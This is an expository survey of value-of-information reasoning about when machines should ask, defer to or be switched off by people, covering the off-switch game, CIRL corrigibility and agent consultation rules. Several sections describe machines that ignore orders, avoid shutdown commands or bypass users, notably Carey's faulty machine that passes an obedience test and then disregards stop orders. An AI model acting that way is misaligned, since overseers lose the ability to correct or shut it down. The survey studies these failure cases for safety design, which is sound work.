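LookOut was an assistant for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, it estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 earlier messages. As Horvitz explains in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with an appointment filled in.

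```
(Message) ------> (Goal)
    |                |
    v                v
[Response] -----> <Value>
```

The rover's diagram takes this shape once the analyst reverses the arrow between the rocks and the reading. LookOut needs no reversal, because its classifier gives the probability of the goal directly from the message.

Each response has one utility if the user has the goal and another if not. Horvitz uses a scale from 0 to 1. The figures here are invented:

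| Response | Goal present | Goal absent |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

acting: p

doing nothing: 1 − 0.7p

asking: 0.7 + 0.1p

Asking overtakes doing nothing when 0.7 + 0.1p = 1 − 0.7p, which gives p = 0.375. Acting overtakes asking when p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.778. LookOut should therefore ask whenever its estimate lies between 0.375 and 0.778. For any two neighbouring responses, the formula is:

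threshold = L / (L + G)

G is how much better the bolder response is than the more cautious one if the person has the goal, and L is how much worse it is if they don't.

The utilities for asking combine the effects of the question, the answer and whatever LookOut does next. If users always answer correctly, LookOut would score 1 whether or not the user has the goal, apart from the bother of the question. That bother therefore lowers the score by 0.2 when the user has the goal and by 0.3 when they do not. An answer is most useful at p = 0.588, where acting and doing nothing are equally good. There it raises the expected score by 0.41, while the bother lowers it by 0.24 on average. If every question lowered the score by a further 0.17, LookOut should never ask.

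The thresholds move with the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Change in utility | LookOut should ask between |
|---|---|---|
| As above | none | 0.375 and 0.778 |
| The user is in a hurry, so a missed chance to help is worse | 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.300 and 0.778 |
| The screen is large, so an unwanted calendar is less of a nuisance | 0 to 0.4 | 0.375 and 0.600 |
| The user is concentrating, so an unwanted question is worse | 0.7 to 0.5 | 0.500 and 0.714 |

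Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Suppose a user lets LookOut act without asking only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.9. This threshold implies that the harm of taking an unwanted action instead of asking is nine times the harm of delaying a wanted action by asking first.

Horvitz also studied when to interrupt. Users took longer to be ready for calendar help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user did not answer a question, LookOut withdrew after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service. If it could not work out which day a message referred to, it could show the whole week instead of guessing. Horvitz reports measurements of the timing, but no test of whether people were better off with the two thresholds than with a simpler rule.

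A machine could also try to learn the goal by watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that watching can leave the machine uncertain when the same action suits more than one goal. Suppose users who want to make an appointment always open the calendar, while users who want to check a date open it half the time and otherwise look at the clock on the screen. If the two goals are equally likely at first, seeing a user open the calendar raises the probability that they want to make an appointment only to 2/3. With the first set of utilities, LookOut should then ask the user.

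### Deferring as a way to get information

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a machine that a person can switch off. The machine can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and let the person either allow the action or switch the machine off. The machine aims to maximize the person's utility, but only the person knows what the action is worth to them.

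Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise:

| Machine's choice | Person wants the action (0.6) | Person does not (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let an unerring person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring to the person is worth 6 − 2 = 4. Clairvoyance about whether the person wants the action is worth the same, because a machine that knew the answer would act in the first case, stop in the second, and also average 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their result is exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative value. The machine gets the same benefit without first receiving the information, by handing the choice to somebody who has it.

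Waiting helps only if what the person wants affects whether they press the switch. If lightning switched the machine off half the time, regardless of what the action was worth, waiting for the lightning would yield only 1. Likewise, an analyst who represents the person as a chance node with no arrow from the action's worth will find no reason for the machine to wait.

People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, deferring yields:

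0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The machine can therefore do better by deferring to a person who is wrong three times in ten than by acting on its own judgement, which would be wrong four times in ten.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action worth U is:

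π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the person misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth +50 or −50 less than 1 per cent of the time. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of deferring is:

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how fast the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its worth, and a correction is a decision that overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because corrections are not random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the shape of the machine's beliefs and the person's mistakes, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

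### Why certainty removes the reason to defer

In the example with stakes of +10 and −10, let p be the probability that the person wants the action. Acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e, so deferring is best when:

e < p < 1 − e

| Probability that the person wants the action | Without the person | With an unerring person | Benefit | Deferring is best if the person's error rate is below |
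|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 | never better |

A machine that is certain what the person wants can learn nothing by asking. At best, it loses nothing by deferring to someone who never errs, but if there is any chance that the person will make a mistake, acting at once has the higher expected utility. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the person is only boundedly rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

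Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and a toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car should not give the child an off switch.

Designers might try to keep a machine deferential by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but it will then sometimes defer when it would do better to act. Suppose people err 10 per cent of the time, so that the machine should defer when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the true probability is 0.95 and the machine uses 0.6, it defers and averages 8.5 instead of 9. If the true probability is 0.6 and the machine uses 0.95, it acts and averages 2 instead of 5. In this example, the loss from overconfidence is six times the loss from excess uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find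 that excess uncertainty does more harm when the machine has many actions to choose from, because it then does worse at picking the one to propose.

The game also assumes that being asked doesn't reduce the person's utility. If each decision reduced it by 1 unit, deferring even to a person who never errs would be worthwhile only when p was between 0.1 and 0.9. If the machine had another way to learn what the person wanted, it might do best to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation.

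In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) raises two further doubts. The theorem about information assumes a particular way of making decisions, so a machine that decides differently might not value learning at all. Even a machine that values learning might not learn what people actually prefer. The second doubt matters because, as the table shows, an error rate of just over 20 per cent is enough to remove the reason for deferring when p = 0.8.

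### When the model of the person is wrong

Designers can try to measure the error rate, but it is harder to discover that the machine's whole model of what people want is wrong.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a machine that receives an order at every step and may obey it or do something else. They call this model a supervision POMDP. The person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters, and the machine has to infer this from the orders. If its model of the person is right, the best such machine never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better unless the person never errs. As it learns, it comes to follow an order only when that is the best action. A car built on this principle would let its owner take over in snow, but might refuse to hand control to a child who switched it to manual driving by accident.

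A machine may wrongly disobey if its model lacks a feature that people care about. Suppose a rover's model of its operator includes only a preference for losing fewer hours. The operator orders a detour around a field of small rocks to spare the wheels. Under the rover's model, this order can only be a mistake, so the rover crosses the field. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, machines whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than machines that always obeyed. Machines whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than machines that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

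Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a sharper example. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine pursues a person's goals while learning what they are. Carey's machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, and gives an order. In one machine in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus:

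| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine is unsure of θ, and the person's order is good evidence about it. But by its formula the risky action is better either way, so the order has no value for it. Without the error, a person who gave the right orders would average 1.5. With it, the average is:

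0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Adding an order to shut down does not help, because the faulty machine has no reason to follow that order either. Uncertainty about the goal protects the person only if the true goal is among the possibilities the machine considers.

One reply is that designers should build the machine to allow for errors in its own formula. Suppose the faulty machine gave a 10 per cent chance to a sign error, and assumed that people give the wrong order once in 200 times. If its formula were right, an order to take the safe action could only be a slip. After such an order, the machine would raise the probability of a sign error from 10 to about 92 per cent, and it would obey. This works very well for an error that somebody has anticipated. Carey answers that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer can reason exactly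 about all possible worlds and values. Designers have to use approximations, which may also contain errors.

Milli and colleagues instead propose a test in which the machine obeys its first few orders without question (ten in their simulation). For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. If its model has the right features and it uses the estimation method they recommend, it should find that it would nearly always have obeyed. If it finds that it often would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying from then on. In the simulation, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

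Carey shows how a machine could pass this test and still be dangerous. Suppose its software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and the machine always carries out the bad one when it chooses for itself. If the person orders the good action every time, the machine predicts each order perfectly, passes the test, and then repeats the bad action forever. If the good action were "shut down", the machine would ignore every later order to stop.

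Another option is to take the decision away from the machine by building in a shutdown command that it must follow. In Carey's example, the person can then order the safe action every time and shut the machine down if it does anything else. This averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can, and the expected loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound machines shut down too. A reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the command lowers the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it raises that reward even slightly.

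Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that overrides the rest of the machine. The module should be simple enough for engineers to verify, and the machine should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one. The off-switch result assumes that the machine's model is right, so his example does not refute it but shows how much it depends on that assumption. This matters because people most need an off switch when something in the machine is wrong.

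### Orders and the graphical criterion

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their criterion for useful observations to the model of supervision by orders. They treat the person's way of giving orders as fixed, so each order is a chance node. A version with a single step looks like this:

```
(Goal) -------> (Order) ------> [Action]
   |                               |
   +----------> <Reward> <---------+
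```

The order is evidence about the goal, and the goal affects the reward, so the criterion keeps the arrow from Order to Action. It also keeps every such arrow in the version with several steps. The graph alone is therefore enough to confirm the claim by Milli and colleagues that a machine can learn about the reward through orders. In CIRL, the person's actions also change the world directly, so the diagram needs an arrow from each of those actions to the next state, but the result is the same.

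But the criterion uses only the graph, so it cannot show that an order will have value. Carey's faulty machine and his sound one have the same graph, yet an order has value only to the sound one.

Adding an arrow from Goal to Action would represent a machine that knows the goal. Applying the criterion would then delete the arrow from Order, because such a machine learns nothing more about the reward from an order. This is the off-switch result about certainty in graphical form. A machine that is wrongly certain ignores orders as if the diagram contained the extra arrow, even though it doesn't know the goal.

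### The person as a second decision-maker

So far, the person's answers have followed fixed probabilities, but a person may answer differently depending on how the machine uses the answers. Multi-agent influence diagrams, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced in 2001, can represent this. Each decision node and each value node belongs to a particular party. Solving the diagram means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no party could do better by changing only its own. Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, note that every multi-agent influence diagram has at least one such equilibrium.

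Suppose the rover's operator can study a picture and be right 90 per cent of the time, or glance at it and be right 70 per cent of the time. After the software has reported "small", a studied answer is worth 1.20 hours to the rover and a glance 0.17, while asking costs half an hour. The operator cares about the rover's time as much as the designers do, but also dislikes the effort of studying:

| Operator's effort is equivalent to | Operator's best choice if asked | Rover's gain from asking | Equilibrium |
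|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | study | 0.70 hours | ask and study |
| 1.5 hours | glance | −0.33 hours | do not ask |

If designers measured 90 per cent accuracy in a supervised test and entered it as a fixed probability, the rover would ask in both cases. It would lose about 20 minutes each time it asked the second operator.

The analyst can solve the off-switch game by working out the person's choice first. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) describes the general method, which is to solve the other party's own influence diagram and then replace their decision with a chance node that follows the solution. Here, the person's solution is to allow the action if its worth is positive. The analyst enters that rule in the chance node's table, which leaves an ordinary influence diagram with one decision, the machine's.

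The method works in this order only if the person's best rule does not depend on the machine's. Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another when the rule followed at the first can change which rule is best at the second. Their test for this uses only the diagram's arrows. According to *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), the test never misses a case of relevance, and any relevance it detects does occur for some choice of numbers and policies. An analyst can draw the results as a second graph, with an arrow for each dependence between decisions. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) explains that equilibria are easier to compute when this graph has no loops.

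The off-switch game has no loop because the person knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, create a loop by giving each party some private information. In their example, a machine has obtained code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the machine knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

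| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code is worth −1 on average and refusing is worth 0. A user with version 2.0 should agree, since running it is worth +2 on average. The average over both users is 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The machine therefore does best by bypassing the user half the time, even though the user never makes a mistake and wants the same thing as the machine.

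The choice of rules is circular because the machine's question now gives the user information, so neither party can choose the best rule without knowing the other's. For example, if the machine asked only about legacy code, a user with version 1.0 should agree instead of refusing.

Communication would remove the problem in this example. If the machine could tell the user which code it had, the user would run it only when it was compatible, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the machine can always defer, without loss, to a person who knows everything it knows. Short of that, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication never lowers the expected payoff, but it can make the best machine defer less often. Designers who want a machine to defer may therefore have to give up some expected payoff.

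When the parties have different goals, either may also use information to steer the other. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) lists manipulation among the reasons a party may care about a decision, along with revealing information to another party or withholding it. A machine that chooses which pictures to send to an operator can influence the operator's answer through what it reveals or withholds.

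An equilibrium assumes that everybody understands the situation and chooses the best policy, but people often do neither. Gal and Pfeffer's network of influence diagrams relaxes this assumption by connecting several multi-agent diagrams, each representing one way a party might be thinking. Special chance nodes give the probability that a party is using each diagram. In their example, two baseball managers have both received expert advice, and each thinks there is a 70 per cent chance the other will simply follow it. Solving the network gives the best policy for each party and, separately, a prediction of what each will actually do.

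The rover's designers might be unsure whether an operator studies pictures or only glances at them. If the operator studies them with probability r, an answer after "small" is worth 0.17 + 1.03r hours, so the rover should ask if r is above about 0.32. The designers would not have to assume that the operator behaves optimally by any measure.

Gal and Pfeffer used a network to beat the top programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, without knowing the programs' strategies in advance. This is evidence that the method can model an opponent over many quick rounds, but a person who answers a machine's occasional questions provides much less data. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) extend multi-agent diagrams to parties who hold different beliefs about which game they are playing and about each other's beliefs. They show that the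 usual equilibria still exist but are often unrealistic, and propose a solution in which each party responds to its own model of the other. Their running example is an AI agent being evaluated.

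## Deciding at every step whether to ask

The rover at the field of rocks only has to decide whether to ask one question, about rocks that don't move. A drone searching for a moving car has a harder problem because it can ask an operator many questions, each answer goes out of date as the car moves, and a question that is useless now may be valuable in a minute. An analyst can model this by repeating the single-question diagram at every step.

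### Repeating the diagram

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker receives only reports about the current state. Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *HARPS*, define a POMDP by seven items:

| Item | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The possible states |
| A | The possible actions |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action |
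| R | The reward for each action in each state |
| Ω | The possible reports |
| O | The probability of each report in each state |
| γ | A discount factor below 1, so that a reward *k* steps away counts γᵏ times as much as one now |

The best policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. The pig breeder, who sees a test result each month but not the disease itself, faces a small problem of this kind.

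To let the machine ask questions, the analyst splits each action into a move and a query:

```
[Move 1] ---------+     [Move 2] -----------+
                  v                         v
(State 1) --> (State 2) --------------> (State 3) --> ...
                  |                         |
                  v                         v
[Ask 1] ----> (Report 2)  [Ask 2] ----> (Report 3)
```

The drawing omits the value nodes and the informational arrows, which run into each Move and Ask from all earlier reports and choices. No arrow leads from Ask to the next state, because a question doesn't move the car. The question affects only the next report, which combines the machine's own observations with the person's answer, or with "no report" if the machine did not ask.

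The machine does not have to store its whole history. Its belief, b, gives the current probability of every state, and this includes everything in the history that matters for the future. After an action *a* and a report *o*, the new belief is proportional to:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum predicts how the state has changed, and the first factor adjusts the prediction for the report, by Bayes' rule.

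A policy must therefore give an action for each of infinitely many possible beliefs. Working from histories is no easier, because their number multiplies at every step, as it did for the pig breeder. Questions add to the problem because the machine can combine any question with any move. With ten moves, 20 questions and the option of asking nothing, it has 210 possible actions at each step. Burks and colleagues describe exact solutions as impractical for all but the simplest POMDPs.

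### Looking one step ahead

A common shortcut is to work out how much each question would improve the next action, subtract the cost of asking, and ignore later questions. Lore, Sweet and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering*, call this myopic. It can underestimate or overestimate a question's value.

Two questions may be worth asking only as a pair, like the urine and blood tests for diabetes. Suppose the rover's software has reported "large", and two operators are on duty. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and an answer takes ten minutes. One answer of "small" lowers the probability of large rocks only from 0.73 to 0.40. The detour is still better at that probability, so a rover that looks one step ahead will not ask. A second "small" would lower it to 0.14, low enough that the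 rover should cross. On average, asking the first operator, and the second only if the first answers "small", saves 0.35 hours of driving and adds 0.23 hours of waiting.

The opposite error occurs when better information is on its way. Suppose the software has reported "small", and a single operator is right 90 per cent of the time and takes half an hour to answer. The rover will also take a second picture at the edge of the field, at no cost, which its software will read with 80 per cent accuracy and independent errors. Looking one step ahead, the answer is worth 1.20 hours, so the rover should ask at once. Planning further ahead gives a different result:

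| Plan | Average hours |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 5.60 |
| Ask at once | 5.59 |
| Take the second picture, then ask only if it reads "large" | 5.26 |

Asking at once is hardly better than never asking, because the second picture would have supplied much of the same information.

Another shortcut is to value a question by how much it reduces uncertainty. Lore and colleagues do this with entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and for simplicity they ignore the cost of asking. By this measure, an answer from an operator who is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.22 bits after the rover's software reports "large" and 0.14 bits after it reports "small". Measured in hours, the same answer is worth nothing after "large" and 0.69 hours after "small".

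In *Collaborative human-autonomy semantic sensing through structured POMDP planning* (2021), Burks, Ahmed and colleagues similarly criticize the designers of earlier search robots for assuming that knowing more about a target's position always helps to catch it. The paper's planner instead chooses questions by their effect on the reward.

Calculating the value of every question during a mission is slow, so Lore and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it. The network's input is a map of the search area, shaded to show where the target is likely to be. The network is trained on simulated searches, so most of the computing is done before the mission. The same method could in principle estimate the value of a series of questions, but what the network learns depends on the measure of value its designers choose.

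### A drone that plans its questions

HARPS, short for Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing, plans a drone's movements and questions together. In simulated trials, the drone had ten minutes to get within 75 metres of a moving target in an area one kilometre square. The target could drive at about 20 metres per second or walk at about 5, while the drone flew at about 15. An operator with access to surveillance cameras could outline and name places on a map. The drone could then ask new questions about each place, such as whether the target was north of the farm.

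Capturing the target earns 100 points and each question subtracts 1. Ignoring discounting, a question is therefore worth asking if it raises the chance of capture by more than one percentage point. The designers supply the probability that the operator answers and the probability that an answer is right, and the drone does not revise either. The designers also assume that the operator's errors are independent of the drone's.

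Before each action, the drone simulates many possible futures from its current belief, with different moves, questions and answers. It then chooses the action with the best average result, so it does not need a complete policy in advance. This method accounts for later questions without examining every history, but its choices are only approximately optimal.

With a simulated operator who answered 90 per cent of the time and was right 90 per cent of the time, the drone captured the target in 82 per cent of 250 trials. Without an operator, it succeeded in 63 per cent. Burks and colleagues also varied the operator's true accuracy and the accuracy the drone assumed. The true accuracy affected performance more, and the drone did slightly better when it assumed too low a figure, though they ran only 50 trials for each combination.

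They then tested the system with 36 people, each of whom helped the simulated drone in three ways:

| Communication | Targets captured |
|---|---|
| Operator only answers the drone's questions | 77.8% |
| Operator only volunteers information | 88.9% |
| Both | 97.2% |
| No operator (40 runs) | 47.5% |

(Their summary table gives 45.5 per cent for the drone alone, but no whole number of captures in 40 runs would produce that figure.)

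The study is good evidence that people's information helped the drone, but it does not show whether planning questions several steps ahead helped, because Burks and colleagues did not compare HARPS with a drone that asked at regular intervals or looked only one step ahead. The drone also made four more captures when people volunteered information than when they only answered questions. That difference may be due to chance, but people can know useful things that a machine would not ask about.

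The participants answered only 57 per cent of the drone's questions on average, and some found it hard to notice when it had asked one. More outlines did not always help, because each one added questions for the planner to consider. The drone failed in three of the four runs with the most outlines, and it tended to repeat its routes. One participant gave false answers to steer it away from a town it kept returning to. HARPS treats false answers as random errors, so it cannot represent an operator who chooses answers for their effect on the drone.

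A robot can also plan when to give a person information. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Perception Dynamics for Informative Robot Communication*, simulate a robot in a maze that chooses at each step between moving and sending a picture to an operator, whose map is inaccurate. The robot predicts how a picture will change the operator's map, using a model trained on data from more than 50 people. In a study with ten participants, it performed about as well as robots that people steered or instructed directly, with much less communication.

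### Confidence thresholds

Language-model agents use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. They too can stop at any step to ask a person. But few designers could write down the states and probabilities of a POMDP for a task like repairing a large program, so many agents follow simpler rules for deciding when to ask.

Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, propose a protocol that lets an agent find a suitable person and send them a message. The agent requests a human in any of three situations:

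- Its confidence in its next action is below a set threshold.
- The action is irreversible, such as deleting a database or transferring money.
- It is stuck in a loop or has taken too many steps without finishing.

In their demonstration, an agent repairing a simulated online service cannot tell which of two configuration files is in use. Its confidence is below the threshold of 0.8, so it asks an engineer. It later asks for permission to restart the service. Liang and colleagues report no trials that measure how often their rules interrupt people or how many mistakes the rules prevent.

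The expected-value rule that Jiang and Wang applied to a team of robots gives a way to check the threshold. If a question costs *c*, a wrong action costs *m* and the person is always right, an agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − c/m:

| Cost of a mistake compared with a question | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.50 |
| 5 times | 0.80 |
| 100 times | 0.99 |

A fixed threshold of 0.8 is therefore right only when a mistake is five times as bad as a question. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives a version of the rule for people who make errors. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and the person is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is true, an agent should ask when its own chance of error exceeds the person's by more than the loss from asking. *CAPTURE* notes that this rule fails if the person is wrong more often when one answer is true than when the other is. A single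 threshold also fails if one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as it is for the rover.

The rule about irreversible actions takes some account of the stakes, but it ignores the chance of a mistake. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it should delete a file, and a wrong deletion would be 50 times as bad as asking a question. Asking would then be twice as bad, on average, as deleting the file without asking. However, the rule does not rely on the agent's confidence, so it works even when the agent is wrongly certain. Carey argues for a simple shutdown module for the same reason.

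### Accuracy with and without advice

Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, study a language model that can use the answers of six advisers. The advisers are other language models, not people. The method estimates how accurate the main model would be with their advice and without it, using four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Estimated probability that the most reliable adviser's answer is right |
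| k | Estimated probability that the main model is right by itself |
| r | Main model's accuracy when it has trustworthy advice |
| d | Amount by which unreliable advice lowers the main model's accuracy |

With advice, the main model's expected accuracy is:

T × r + (1 − T) × (k − d)

It should use the advice if this is at least k. If r is greater than k and d is greater than zero, the condition becomes:

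T ≥ d / (r − k + d)

This has the same form as LookOut's thresholds, with d as the possible loss and r − k as the possible gain. For example, if r is 0.80 and d is 0.15, a model that is right 65 per cent of the time by itself should use the advice when T is at least 0.50. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time should use it when T is at least 0.75, because the possible gain is smaller.

The method learns these quantities from questions whose answers somebody has checked. To test it, Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with plausible wrong ones. The results for one main model, Qwen3-14B, on the harder group of tasks were:

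| Share of answers replaced | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy if it always sees the advice | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| How often BaRe-Mem uses the advice | 90% | 76% | 21% |

The method therefore accounts for the risk that bad advice will make an agent perform worse, which a simple confidence threshold ignores. But it doesn't consider how serious a mistake is. Judged by accuracy alone, an answer from the rover's operator would look four times as useful after a reading of "large" as after "small", although it saves far more time after "small".

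The formula also has no penalty for asking. BaRe-Mem has to read the advisers' answers before it can estimate T, so it decides only whether to use advice it already has. That may be acceptable with cheap models, but if the adviser were a person, BaRe-Mem would already have interrupted them.

### Learning when to consult

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) include the cost of consulting and learn the rest from results. Here too the adviser is a stronger language model, not a person. A cheaper model does the work, and a separate controller called ARIA decides when it should get advice. ARIA can consult the adviser up to four times per task: before a step, when progress stalls, or just before the cheaper model delivers its result.

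The controller distinguishes only 24 situations, defined by the stage of the task, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. In training, it tries both choices and records the average score that follows each one. The score for a task is:

Y − λ × (c / Δ) × N

Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations, c is the average cost per consultation, and Δ is the average cost of consulting at every opportunity. With λ at 0.10, consulting at every opportunity lowers the score by about a tenth of what a solved task adds. Because the score comes at the end, a consultation gets credit for benefits many steps later, which the one-step method would miss.

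Sowietzki and colleagues compared ARIA with other ways of choosing when to consult, on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and customer service (τ²-bench). The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| When the cheaper model gets advice | Software repairs | Command line | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
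| At random | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| When the agent's own planning model chooses | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| At every opportunity, up to four times | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| At the start and end, and when stuck | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| When ARIA chooses | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Stronger model does the whole task | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

On software repairs, ARIA cost $22.09, compared with $11.48 for the cheaper model alone and $45.90 for the stronger one. It asked for advice about as often as the random method (2.78 times per task versus 2.53), so most of its advantage over that method came from when it asked. Its lead over the fixed rule was smaller, with 10 more successes in 150 attempts, and the two were equal on command-line work. Sowietzki and colleagues conclude that a learned policy is most useful when the tasks resemble one another.

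The agent did poorly with its own planning model because it seldom consulted a person. On software repairs it averaged 0.41 consultations per task, and 77 per cent of them came in the final third of the work. This is a reason to doubt rules that depend on an agent's judgement of when it needs help.

Good timing did not ensure that the agent used the advice. In 58 per cent of ARIA's failures on software repairs, the main fault was that the cheaper model did not act on relevant input it had received. ARIA's scores reflect this waste on average, because unused advice brings no benefit, but the controller cannot predict which advice the agent will ignore.

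ARIA also treats every failed task as equally bad. Its 24 situations do not distinguish between an agent about to delete a customer's records and one about to correct a spelling mistake, so the controller cannot ask more readily when failure would do more harm.

### Agents that question their users

Other designers calculate the value of each question directly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that assigns probabilities to what a user might mean. It simulates acting after a clarifying question and compares the result with acting at once, taking into account a penalty for asking. REVOIR was more successful with fewer questions than several alternatives, including one that chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty.

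*Value of Information* compares the same kind of calculation with confidence thresholds and other methods in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, and its largest advantage, 1.36 points of utility, came when the penalty for asking was high. A tuned threshold can therefore work well, but it must be retuned when the task changes.

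The rules differ in which parts of expected utility they include:

| Rule | Cost of a mistake | Cost of asking | Whether an answer could change the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2H | only a list of irreversible actions | no | no |
| BaRe-Mem | no, all errors count equally | no | on average, from past results |
| ARIA | no, all failures count equally | yes | on average, from past results |
| REVOIR and *Value of Information* | yes | yes | yes, for each question |

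The method in the last row requires the most from designers, who must supply a utility for each outcome and probabilities for what the user wants and how they will answer. If REVOIR only looks ahead one question before acting, it can also miss a pair of questions that are useful only together, like those to the rover's two operators.

### Passing the case to a person

Learning to defer is a related approach in which a classifier hands some cases to an expert and accepts the expert's answer. The simplest version compares two chances of error for each case *x*, and defers if:

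P(classifier wrong | x) > P(expert wrong | x) + cost of the expert

Low confidence alone therefore doesn't justify deferring. A classifier with 60 per cent confidence in its label for a blurred image should not defer to an expert who would be right only 55 per cent of the time. When all errors are equally bad, this comparison gives the right choice between the two answers. But it leaves out the option of combining them, which can be better than relying on either alone.

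*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method that learns which expert to use as cases arrive. One experiment uses labels that people gave to small photographs. The researchers divided the labels among three simulated experts and added errors, so that each expert was knowledgeable about only four of the ten kinds of object. The penalty for consulting an expert who was right was about a twentieth of the penalty for an error. A simpler rule kept every case on which the classifier was at least 50 per cent confident and sent the rest to an expert at random. The experts chosen by the learned method were substantially more accurate on the cases they received than those chosen by the simpler rule.

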